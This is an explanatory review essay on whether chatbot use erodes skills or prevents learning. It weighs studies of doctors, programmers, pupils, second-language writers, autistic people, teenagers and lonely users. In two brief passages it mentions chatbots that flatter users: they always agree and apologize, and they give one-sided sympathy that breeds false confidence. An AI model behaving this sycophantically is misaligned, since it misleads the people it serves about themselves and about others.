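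Dolan also reports a workplace study of three autistic interns, whose replies to their job coaches improved soon after they began using Noora. Research in ordinary classes is scarce. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) followed 25 students on a psychotherapy course for five weeks. It compared ways of reviewing their practice sessions, so it doesn't show how much the students would have learned without the tool.

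### When practice with a machine should carry over

Practice is more likely to carry over to real situations if it resembles them. Zohar, Benhamou and Laban (2026), in *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults*, cite an analysis of 52 training studies in which the realism of the setting was among the strongest predictors of transfer. By this standard, an ordinary chatbot offers poor practice for dealing with people. One of the five autistic adults they interviewed complained that AI always agrees and apologizes, so "you learn that you succeed more than you'll actually succeed with other people".

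Shaikh and colleagues had the same problem when they simply told GPT-4 to act out a conflict. The character offered solutions even if the user had made no effort to settle the conflict. So they had the program choose a strategy for the character and estimate how close the conflict was to a resolution before writing each reply. The character then gave in only after the user had made several cooperative moves. Two evaluators ranked these replies as more realistic than those from the plain version, and the difference was largest late in the conversation.

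Even the successful tests used people who behaved rather like the software. The researcher in the Rehearsal trial retaliated against threats and softened after repeated cooperation, as the simulated opponents did. The video calls in the Noora trial included remarks designed to invite sympathy, like those the participants had practised on. In ordinary life, people may stay angry after a good apology, or say they are fine when they aren't.

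Text practice leaves out much of what makes conversation difficult. The adults interviewed by Zohar and colleagues wanted feedback on when to speak, eye contact and reading body language. People can't practice any of these by typing. Kumar and colleagues designed their scenarios for strangers, acquaintances and coworkers. They argue that comforting a close friend or relative takes the same underlying skill, but they did not test this, and what to say to a sister depends on decades of shared history.

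Ruth could still get useful practice by having a chatbot play her sister, as long as she writes her own lines and the character doesn't give in too easily. If the character forgives her as soon as she apologizes, she will have practiced a conversation she is unlikely to have with her sister.

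## Are learners at greater risk than people who already have the skill?

Suppose Ruth is experienced at writing funding applications, and her charity hires Daniel, who has never written one. Both let ChatGPT write their applications for a year. Daniel may not learn how to write them, and Ruth may lose some of her skill. Daniel seems worse off, because Ruth can still tell when a draft is bad. But Ruth has more skill to lose, and Daniel may learn something from drafts that would teach her nothing.

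The evidence of harm is stronger for learners, partly because researchers have mostly studied students. It is less clear which learners lose most.

### Younger and older pupils

If chatbots do the most harm to people with the least skill, they should harm the youngest pupils most. Strömberg and colleagues found this pattern in a Chinese county. Six to ten months after starting to use AI, pupils in grades 7 to 9 scored 24% lower on monthly exams, while those in grades 10 to 12 scored 17% lower.

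The American maths records that Rismanchian and colleagues analysed show the opposite pattern. The table shows how much the time spent on word problems changed relative to graph problems in the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release.

| Students | Change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 (about age 10) | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
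| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

These results are compatible because the Chinese figures are losses per chatbot user, while the American figures average over users and non-users. Suppose using a chatbot cuts a student's time on word problems by 31%. If everyone in a year group used one, the group's average time would fall by 31%, but if only a quarter did, it would fall by about 8%. So a middle school pupil who uses a chatbot may cut back on that time as much as a high school student who does. The American figures for younger pupils also cover only time, because Rismanchian and colleagues had test results only for college students.

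Supervision could explain both patterns. Rismanchian and colleagues suggest that older American students do more of their work alone, with less oversight. Teachers in the Chinese county, by contrast, said that older students there had more supervised coursework and stricter limits on AI. In both countries, then, the effect was larger among students who had more freedom to use a chatbot unsupervised. Neither team measured supervision, so this explanation remains a guess.

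Some of the gap between younger and older Chinese students may also come from differences in how widely scores vary on each exam. Long-term users' losses on the entrance exams were 24% in grade 9 and 18% in grade 12, but they were closer when measured in standard deviations, at 1.5 and 1.3.

### Strong and weak students

Strömberg and colleagues also divided students into thirds by their exam scores in September 2022, before chatbots spread. The top third lost 24% on monthly exams and the bottom third 16%. On the entrance exams, the losses were 18% and 11%.

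At Middlebury, by contrast, the stronger students benefited more. According to the July 2026 version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised knowledge-test scores by 0.06 SD among students in the bottom quarter for SAT scores and by 0.40 SD among those in the third quarter. When the researchers grouped students by college grades instead, the gain was 0.05 SD in the bottom quarter and 0.19 to 0.29 SD in the other three. In the cover-letter experiments, Lira and colleagues found no difference by baseline skill.

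The Middlebury differences are tentative. Each quarter of the 211 students contains about 50 people, half of them with AI, so each estimate could be wrong by roughly half a standard deviation in either direction.

Strong students' larger loss in Chinese partly reflects their higher starting scores. Strömberg and colleagues express every loss as a percentage of the average score of all students who had not started using AI, which they set at 100. If scores follow a bell curve with the spread they report, and students keep roughly the same rank, the top third averages about 116 and the bottom third about 84. Strong students' fall of 24 points would then be 21% of their starting average, and weak students' fall of 16 points would be 19%, so the two groups may have lost almost the same share.

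Strong students could also both lose more from skipping work and gain more from help because they learn more per hour. For example, a strong student might learn 10 points' worth of material an hour and a weaker one six. If a chatbot leads both to skip an hour of homework, the strong student loses 10 points and the weaker one loses six. If both work the full hour and the chatbot helps them learn 20% faster, the strong student gains 2 points and the weaker one gains 1.2. The first case resembles homework in China, where students could stop early, and the second resembles the Middlebury experiment, where the time was fixed at 35 minutes. Neither study tested this explanation.

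Motivation probably mattered too. The Middlebury students had signed up for a proctored study in which their pay depended on how well they did, whereas a student doing homework may only want to finish it. Being good at school did not seem to prevent students from outsourcing their homework. In China, students who apparently did so had earlier exam scores similar to those of students who did not.

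The top third in China also started using AI two to three months before the bottom third, when the estimated losses were larger. This explains at most about one point of the eight-point gap, because the losses shrank slowly, from 25% to 16% over more than two years.

Boys in the Chinese county lost slightly more than girls on monthly exams (21.6% compared with 18.4%). Boys reported using AI for more hours a week, which accounts for 2.7 points of the 3.2-point difference. At Middlebury, women gained 0.46 SD more than men on the first session's test, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.079).

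### Experienced doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss in experts is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). It covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had nearly 28 years of experience on average and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. They then ran it on randomly chosen days. The software does image recognition, so it has little in common with a chatbot.

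Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies on days without AI in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. However, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, and the doctors found advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, about as often as before.

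The main criticism is that other changes could explain the fall. Zhou (2025), reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed in several ways and doubts that statistical adjustment fully corrected for these differences. Budzyń and colleagues also did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

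Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period. The study counted 734 procedures with AI, about 39 per doctor on average, and it is hard to see how so few could erode an ability that each doctor had built over thousands. A change of habit seems more likely. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that constant exposure can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. Zhou also cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved over less of a colonoscopy video when software marked the growths. Doctors used to waiting for the marks might search less thoroughly without them.

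*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of them had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had performed more than 1,000. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

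| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse once the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may fade once the AI is gone.

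The trial is reassuring about large, lasting skill loss, but it can't rule out a modest one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial provides even less evidence about missed learning. The less experienced doctors took part in the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and they might have improved in that time if they hadn't had AI. The trial had no comparison group of similar doctors who never had it. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little left to learn.

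A smaller study had more encouraging results for training with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with computer-aided detection software later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it. But the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors.

### Experienced programmers learning something new

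An experienced person becomes a learner again when a job requires something unfamiliar. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this situation in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, the trial of 52 software developers used earlier to explain Cohen's d. Most had been coding for at least four years, but none had used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

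The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The paper describes the gap as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

Experience did not seem to protect developers. Those without AI scored higher on average than those with it at every level of experience, although only four people in the study had coded for three years or less.

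How developers used the chatbot was more closely related to their scores. Twelve had it write or repair most of their code. Shen and Tamkin sorted them into three groups, which averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another 12 asked for explanations, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. The four people who repeatedly asked the chatbot to fix or check their code scored lowest. They were also the slowest, at 31 minutes on average, so spending longer on a task did not guarantee learning more from it. The groups had between two and seven members, and the developers chose how to use the chatbot, so these differences are only suggestive.

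A developer's blog post, *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, argues that the comparison was unfair because the developers without AI also lacked code completion, which most programmers are used to, and had to work fast in an unfamiliar browser window. That is a good reason not to treat them as typical programmers working without AI, but worse tools should have left them less time to learn about Trio. They still did better on the quiz, even though four of the 26 did not finish the second task. The post's more serious objection is that the quiz came straight after the tasks and there was no later test, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a week.

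Newcomers to a field may also practise differently from people already in it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how people build elite skills, found that newer users practised in a style consistent with AI assistance, and that this was not because established users had taken up AI. The study does not show that AI caused the difference. If AI did cause it, chatbots may be changing how people learn a skill more than how experts maintain one.

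### How fast an unused skill fades

Ruth's risk depends partly on how long her skill would last without practice. People forget newly learned facts quickly. The Middlebury students who had no AI studied their topic for only about half an hour. They answered 56.3% of questions correctly just afterwards and 49.5% about a week later, although the second test was longer, so some of the fall may come from different questions. Ruth, by contrast, has kept practising funding applications for years after learning to write them. Psychologists call this **overlearning**, and it generally slows forgetting.

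People can eventually lose even well-practised skills. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of a group of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, but it had taken over their work in much the same way. The study can't show how fast they forgot, because nobody had tested them during those years.

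Ruth is also unlikely to stop writing completely. Even if ChatGPT drafts all her applications, she may still write emails, reports and notes for trustees. These keep up her grammar and her ability to explain things, but they give her less practice at making a case to a funder. The skills she uses only in applications will probably decline first.

If she did lose some of her skill, she could probably recover it faster than Daniel could learn it from scratch, because people usually relearn things faster than they first learned them. This is a reason to worry more about missed learning than about lost skill.

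### What this means for writers

The colonoscopy studies tested whether doctors could spot something on a screen, so the closest equivalent in writing is proofreading. If ChatGPT always marks Ruth's mistakes, she may read her own drafts less carefully when it is unavailable. The mistakes she misses could embarrass her in front of a funder, but they wouldn't mean she had forgotten how to plan an application, and she might start reading carefully again within days.

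Shen and Tamkin's experiment is more relevant if Ruth has to write something new, such as her first submission to a parliamentary inquiry. She is an expert writer but a beginner at that kind of document. If ChatGPT writes it, she may finish the job without learning what such a submission needs. The developers missed practice at finding errors, among other things, and Ruth might likewise be less able to spot a weak argument in her next submission.

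Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which people used AI for writing tasks at work, such as a performance review or a welcoming email. People did better work with AI, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks that they did alone. This suggests that they learned little from the AI's help, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

Autor and colleagues compare experienced and inexperienced patent lawyers more directly. Only the senior lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, which is evidence against the idea that experts have little to learn from a chatbot's examples. Senior lawyers may be better at telling which parts of a draft are worth copying. If the same is true of funding applications, Ruth could learn a useful way to present a budget from ChatGPT's draft, while Daniel might copy its weak opening as readily as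 its good ending.

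## What differs for second-language writers, disabled people, teenagers and the lonely?

Ruth writes in her first language, learned to write well before chatbots existed, and has friends she can ring when she is upset. Many chatbot users lack at least one of these advantages. They may gain more from a chatbot than Ruth does, and some have more to lose by skipping practice.

### Writing in a second language

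Suppose Leila, who grew up speaking Persian, joins Ruth's charity. She knows the housing system well, but she takes twice as long as Ruth to write a funding application in English, and readers may notice her grammar before her argument. ChatGPT can turn her notes into fluent English in seconds. Such help probably explains much of why international applicants' essays improved more than Americans' in the master's applications that Isley and colleagues studied.

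Leila's English could suffer, though. Learners who have to put a point into words themselves discover which words and structures they are missing. Many linguists think this helps them learn, an idea called the output hypothesis. Leila misses this practice if she types her notes in Persian and pastes the model's English version into the application. If she drafts in English and studies the model's corrections, she gets comments on every sentence, which few language teachers have time to give.

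Whether Leila should mind relying on a model to write her English depends on what she needs English for. A chemist in Tehran who uses English only to publish may lose little by having a model write the prose. Leila also has to speak to tenants and argue with landlords, so English is a skill worth having for her.

The two language-learning experiments that Contractor and Reyes included had mixed results on unaided tests. Practising with a chatbot improved Nigerian students' English, but ChatGPT did not clearly help British learners of Esperanto.

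For unsupervised use, the best evidence comes from the Chinese county, where pupils learn English as a foreign language. AI users lost more marks in English than in Chinese, but they were also more likely to use AI for English (55% of all pupils did, compared with 30–40% for Chinese and about 80% for any purpose). If they lost marks only in the subjects they used AI for, the loss for each pupil who did so was:

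English: 17% × 80/55 ≈ 25%

Chinese: 9% × 80/40 = 18%, or 9% × 80/30 = 24%

So pupils who used a chatbot for their first language may have lost nearly as much as those who used one for English. The doubts about the overall size of these losses apply to both figures.

A learner's proficiency may matter more than the language. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) cites Warschauer and colleagues, who argue that proficient learners choose among a chatbot's suggestions while weaker ones tend to trust them all. A learner who can't tell a formal phrase from a pompous one can't learn the difference from a draft that contains both.

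Second-language writers also risk being falsely accused of using AI. In a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, AI detectors wrongly flagged these writers' texts as AI-generated more than half the time. A student who avoids chatbots to protect her English could therefore still be accused of using one. Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, note that newer detectors are more accurate, so the rate may have fallen.

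### Dyslexia and the word "overreliance"

Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty with reading and spelling words accurately and fluently. Suppose Sam, a caseworker at the charity, has dyslexia. He can explain a tenant's case clearly in a meeting, but he needs an hour to check a one-page letter and still misses errors. If ChatGPT corrects his spelling, he can send the letter the same morning.

Sam may rely on this help for the rest of his career without overrelying on it, just as someone can wear glasses every day. Years of checking his own letters haven't made him a reliable speller, so he loses little useful practice. He would be overrelying if he also let ChatGPT decide what his letters should argue, which he can do well himself, or if he sent them without noticing that it had changed a date or softened a demand. He may be more likely than Ruth to miss such changes, because rereading a page takes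 him more effort.

Children with dyslexia can improve their reading and spelling with structured teaching, so a nine-year-old who dictates everything to a chatbot might miss learning that would still help her.

An ordinary unaided test would mislead here, because taking away Sam's chatbot would also take away his help with spelling. His marks would fall even if his ability to plan and argue had not changed. A fairer test would remove the chatbot but let him use a basic spellchecker or dictation software, with the same aids before and after the period of chatbot use.

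Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Among AI users, 53% of those who found it hard to write essays used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 46% of the others. The figures don't distinguish between reasons for struggling with essays, or show whether AI helped these children do the work or avoid it.

### Autistic people and social messages

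A manager replies to an autistic employee's proposal with "Interesting approach." This could be praise or a polite objection. A chatbot can explain both readings, suggest a question that would clarify which one the manager meant, and check whether the employee's answer sounds curt. The employee could ask a colleague instead, but may not want to reveal the difficulty or ask for help several times a day.

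It isn't obvious which skill an autistic employee fails to practise when a chatbot rewrites their blunt emails in a conventional tone. Many autistic people argue that they don't simply lack social skill, but that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, which researchers call the double empathy problem. If the chatbot rewrites every blunt email, the autistic employee does all the adapting and colleagues never get used to directness. On this view, a conventional tone is more a workplace requirement than a skill worth having for its own sake.

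Working out what other people mean is useful to anyone, and someone who pastes every message into a chatbot gets less practice at it. The employee could keep practising by guessing what a message means first, then comparing the guess with the chatbot's interpretation and with what the manager does next. Meetings leave no time to consult a chatbot, so they would be hardest for someone who has only ever copied its replies.

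A chatbot's advice can also be one-sided, because it has only the user's account of what happened. An employee who mistakes praise for an insult will describe it as an insult, and a sycophantic model will probably respond with sympathy. That could give the employee false confidence, a problem that one of Zohar and colleagues' autistic interviewees complained about.

The encouraging results of the Noora trial may not apply to people who have ChatGPT write their messages for them, because the trial's participants came up with their own replies.

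### Teenagers and companions

Teenagers use chatbots for company more often than adults do, but fewer do so than the headline figures suggest. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media report, found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Its definition included using ChatGPT as a companion, and many respondents used companions out of curiosity or for entertainment. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives Pew Research Center's figures for the same age group.

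| Survey | People | Company or emotional support | Practising conversation or social skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | 12% for emotional or mental health support; 9% as a friend | 18% |
| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | 12% for emotional support or advice; 16% for casual conversation | No figure |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17 | 37% of AI users have discussed feelings or personal problems | 40% of AI users |

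The figure for emotional support was 12% in both of the first two surveys, close to the 10% of adults in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues. The 2026 figures are higher partly because they count anyone who has ever done these things with any kind of AI. Only 13% of AI users discussed their feelings with it at least weekly, and 15% practised social skills that often.

The newest survey suggests that many young people use chatbots without much enthusiasm. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 73% of 13-year-olds had used one, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot".

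Robb and Mann also asked companion users whether they had applied social skills in real life after practising them with a companion. Thirty-nine percent said they had, most often for starting conversations (18%), while 11% mentioned apologizing or resolving conflicts. Another 60% said they didn't use companions to practise. None of the listed answers fit a teenager who had practised a skill but never used it, or had used it and failed, so the 39% doesn't show how often practice carries over to real life. Fewer than 10% of users chose practising social skills as one of their main reasons for using companions.

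The people who most need to practise social skills may be more likely to do so with AI. In the 2026 survey, 47% of AI users who had a hard time making friends had practised conversations or social skills with AI, compared with 37% of those who found making friends easy. They have the most to gain if the practice works, but if it leads them to expect people to be as agreeable as a chatbot, they have fewer friends who could show them otherwise.

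The case for special concern about teenagers is that they are still learning to deal with people. Robb and Mann call adolescence a critical time for developing social skills and independence in relationships. A 14-year-old who takes her first serious quarrel with a friend to a chatbot may miss the experience of making up, whereas an adult who avoids a difficult conversation has usually had many others. A third of the teenage AI companion users in Robb and Mann's survey had at some point chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation, though about half of those had done so only once or twice.

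On the other hand, 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions, and only 6% did the reverse. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether they see their friends less than they used to.

Developmental researchers are also cautious about cause and effect. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students by the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity. Students who used AI when distressed were more likely to report poor mental health, but Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, says the data can't show which came first. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks preliminary data suggest that struggling children seek out AI and that using it may then make their problems worse. None of this research measures social skill, which would require watching teenagers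 deal with one another over several years.

### How starting loneliness changed the trial results

Lonely people may have the social skills they need and lack only company. A widower who has moved to a new town can be an excellent listener but know nobody there. A chatbot would displace little human contact in his life, because he has little. But some psychologists think loneliness, like hunger, pushes people to seek what they lack. If talking to a chatbot dulls his loneliness, he may put off joining the local choir.

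The four-week ChatGPT trial gives only weak evidence on whether lonely people fare worse. Fang and colleagues found that lonelier people remained lonelier, but the gap shrank slightly: a one-point difference at the start, on a scale from 1 to 4, became a difference of about 0.88 points at the end. This may only be regression to the mean. People who score unusually high one day, perhaps after a bad week, tend to score closer to average the next time, whatever they do in between. The most sociable participants also became somewhat less sociable. Because everyone used ChatGPT, we can't tell from the trial whether regression to the mean or the chatbot caused these changes.

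Fang and colleagues also report that personal conversations led people who already socialized little to socialize even less (a coefficient of −0.04, p = 0.02). This result is hard to interpret because, in the usual kind of model, a negative coefficient would mean that personal topics reduced socializing more among people who started out more sociable. The researchers also tested many such combinations, so chance could easily have produced one result of this size.

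People with a strong tendency to become attached to others, and those who avoided their own emotions, were lonelier at the end of the trial, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely they had been at the start. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial became more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory.

In the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano divided the 78 Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on loneliness, mental health, self-esteem, social health and neuroticism. The more vulnerable group did not report a greater effect on their social lives than the less vulnerable group did (p = 0.40). Lonelier people were also no more likely to see Replika as human-like.

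This test could have missed a real difference. With groups this small, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.65 SD. It also measured the size of the reported effect but not its direction, so if Replika had harmed vulnerable users and helped the others by the same amount, the two groups would have scored the same.

Few participants became attached enough to Replika to keep using it after the trial. In a survey four weeks later, 22% of the Replika users who responded said they had continued, compared with 62% of the people who had played word games. But the researchers had assigned them to Replika, so they may have been less keen on it than people who seek out an AI companion.

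Surveys suggest that some people who seek out a chatbot lack other support. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* covers a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, of whom 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those users, 65%, or about 8% of everyone surveyed, said they had turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. Neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced care than when it was part of wider support, though people without other care may have had worse problems at the start.

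For people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to, a chatbot should be compared with having nobody rather than with a friend. In the University of British Columbia trial, first-year students became less lonely when the researchers gave them someone to text, which suggests that a human texting partner is better than either a chatbot or nobody.

### Four types of reliance in one student body

These comparisons all assume that members of a group use chatbots in the same way. Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates at one American university, where more than half of students belong to ethnic minorities. The undergraduates rated 20 statements about how they used AI for academic writing, such as "I incorporate AI suggestions into drafts with minimal revision". Hossain then assigned each student to the type on which they scored highest.

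| Type | Share of students | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 34.3% | For a definite purpose, with careful checking |
| Instrumental | 30.9% | For limited tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence |
| Dialogic | 30.4% | To develop ideas and text over several rounds |
| Dependent | 4.5% | To do whole writing tasks, with little checking |

Strategic users averaged 2.3 on a 1-to-7 scale for using AI to plan their writing, while instrumental users averaged 4.6, a gap of 1.49 SD. The gap in weekly AI use between children who find essays hard (53%) and those who don't (46%) is much smaller, about 0.2 SD if the tendency to use AI follows a bell curve. This comparison is rough because the two surveys measured different things in different age groups. It is also partly circular, because Hossain sorted students by how they used AI and then found that they used it differently. Still, it is a reason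 not to assume that Leila outsources her writing because English is her second language.

The types are less distinct than they look in the table. Scores for instrumental and dialogic use were so closely related (a correlation of 0.77) that the questionnaire could not clearly separate them. The dependent type contains only 17 students. About 13% of the students who answered an open question refused to use AI on principle. The scoring still gave every student a type, so the strategic group mixes careful users with people who don't use AI at all.

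This also affects the study's most surprising result, that strategic users scored lowest for writing quality and critical thinking. Students rated how much AI had helped them with each, so anyone who used it sparingly was bound to score low. Hossain draws the same conclusion and warns against treating the scores as a measure of writing ability. The students took no test without AI, so the study can't show which type of use protects skill.

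Confidence may explain some of the differences between individuals. Jelson and colleagues recorded 77 students writing an essay with ChatGPT. Some asked only for its opinion on the topic, and others had it write everything. Students' confidence in their own writing predicted how often they used ChatGPT.

### Who has another route, and what happens without the chatbot?

To separate harmful reliance from useful support, it helps to ask whether the person already had the skill, or another way to get the same result, and how they would manage if they lost access to the chatbot.

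| Group | Existing skill or other route | If the chatbot is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | Often write well in their first language; an editor can help, at a price | Slower and plainer English; learners who outsourced may have made little progress |
| People with dyslexia | May argue well but spell unreliably; spellcheckers and dictation do part of the job | They lose access to correct prose, even if their skill is unchanged |
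| Autistic people | Varies widely; some have a friend or coach they trust | They lose a private way to check messages, and may have had less practice at judging them |
| Teenagers | Still learning; most have friends and adults to learn with | They may discover that they never learned the skill |
| Lonely people | May have the skill but lack company | They lose some comfort, and perhaps their only confidant |

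Most evidence on how people cope without AI comes from users' own guesses. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 20% of young AI users said a month without it would be hard, as did 42% of those who used it daily. Among those who used AI for homework, 16% said they had difficulty starting or finishing it when AI wasn't available. We can't tell from these answers whether a child has lost the habit of trying or always found homework hard and now has some help.

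A teenager who could write the essay alone needs a reason to do so, and restricting the chatbot might provide one. But restricting it would not teach Sam to spell or give a lonely student someone to talk to, so they would first need another source of help or company.

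## Does losing a skill matter if the chatbot is always available?

Suppose Ruth can no longer write a funding application alone, but ChatGPT writes good ones whenever she needs them. It isn't obvious that she has lost anything worth keeping. The objection runs like this:

1. People have handed skills over to tools for thousands of years and have been better off for it.
2. The time a tool saves goes to better uses.
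3. The tool will still be there when people need it.
4. So losing a skill to a chatbot does no harm.

If the argument works, Ruth's failing every unaided test would matter no more than being unable to light a fire without matches. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* describes a supporting theory, the "extended mind" of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who propose that a person's mind includes both their brain and the tools that help them think. On that view, testing Ruth without her chatbot is like testing her without part of her memory.

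### Writing, calculators and satellite navigation

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who invents writing and promises that it will improve people's memories. King Thamus replies that people who trust in writing will stop practising their memory and become forgetful. He adds that pupils who read a lot without a teacher will seem wise without being so.

Thamus was at least partly right about memory. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) cite considerable evidence that people who can store information outside their heads while learning are less likely to recall it later, partly because they put in less effort. But writing preserves far more than anyone could memorize, and few people would give it up for a better memory. The studies reviewed in *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* covered only hours or days, so they can't establish what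 a lifetime of such help does.

Calculators seem to have done little damage. According to Tes, a review of international research for two British education charities found that calculators do not generally harm pupils' arithmetic, and can improve it when they are part of teaching mental methods. The Hechinger Report quotes a more cautious American panel, which warned in 2008 that calculators would harm fluency to the degree that they kept calculation from becoming automatic. Even the more favourable view comes with conditions. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* advises that pupils should still know their number facts and that primary schools should not use calculators every day. So this case shows that pupils can keep a skill if teachers go on teaching it, but not that losing the skill would be harmless.

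Satellite navigation is a closer parallel to outsourcing, because drivers hand over the whole task and no teacher makes them practise. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes. Drivers with greater lifetime use of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime.

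Dahmani and Bohbot infer that navigation devices caused the decline, because heavy users had not thought they had a poor sense of direction. But people can misjudge their own sense of direction, and 13 people is a very small sample. In a group that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the significant correlations that such small studies find tend to be larger than the true ones.

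Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) combined 18 studies in *GPS Use and Navigation Ability* and found that people who used satellite navigation more had poorer mental maps and rated their sense of direction lower. They judged 69% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. The links were very weak, as Hedrih (2024) notes in *Use of GPS might reduce environmental knowledge and sense of direction*, and GPS use was not significantly linked to how well people found their way. People who already get lost easily may use GPS more.

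These cases partly support the objection, since people have accepted modest losses in exchange for large benefits. But earlier tools took over less. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* contrasts search engines, which take over memory, and calculators, which take over computation, with generative AI, which can also take over reasoning and evaluation. The psychologist Evan Risko, one of Cash's co-authors, told Time (2026) that offloading is starting to reach "the things we thought were cognitively ours".

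### Lost skills, basic abilities and saved time

Cash and colleagues expect basic abilities, such as working memory, to hold up better than specific skills, because training hardly changes basic abilities. People who practise a memory task get better at that task without improving their working memory much overall.

This is reassuring, but training studies add practice to an ordinary life, whereas relying on a chatbot removes some. Removing practice could matter more, just as someone who already walks everywhere gains little from an extra mile a day but would lose a lot by staying in bed. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly, and they leave open whether decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, could lower them.

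The claim that saved time goes to better uses has less support. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites studies in which AI helped customer-support staff resolve problems faster and professionals in other jobs finish writing tasks sooner, and it warns against assuming that the freed effort is lost. But working faster doesn't show that people used the saved time for something more worthwhile. The Chinese students who saved more than two hours a week on homework did worse in their exams.

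### Judging a text without being able to write one

Ruth still has to decide whether the application ChatGPT wrote is good enough to send, and judging a text takes some of the same skills as writing one. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants tackled unfamiliar data-science tasks. Those with AI did the tasks better, but they were worse at answering technical questions about the new skills and at identifying the AI's limitations. They were also more confident in the AI.

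Judging writing is a partly separate skill from producing it, since a good editor may be unable to write the novels she improves. Dolan reports that in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people who were better at solving unfamiliar problems were also better at resisting the chatbot's wrong answers. Cash and colleagues expect this kind of general ability to survive.

This reply to the objection weakens as models improve. If ChatGPT almost never makes a mistake, Ruth loses little by being unable to catch one. She would still have to check that an application promises only what her charity can deliver, but that depends more on knowing the charity than on writing well.

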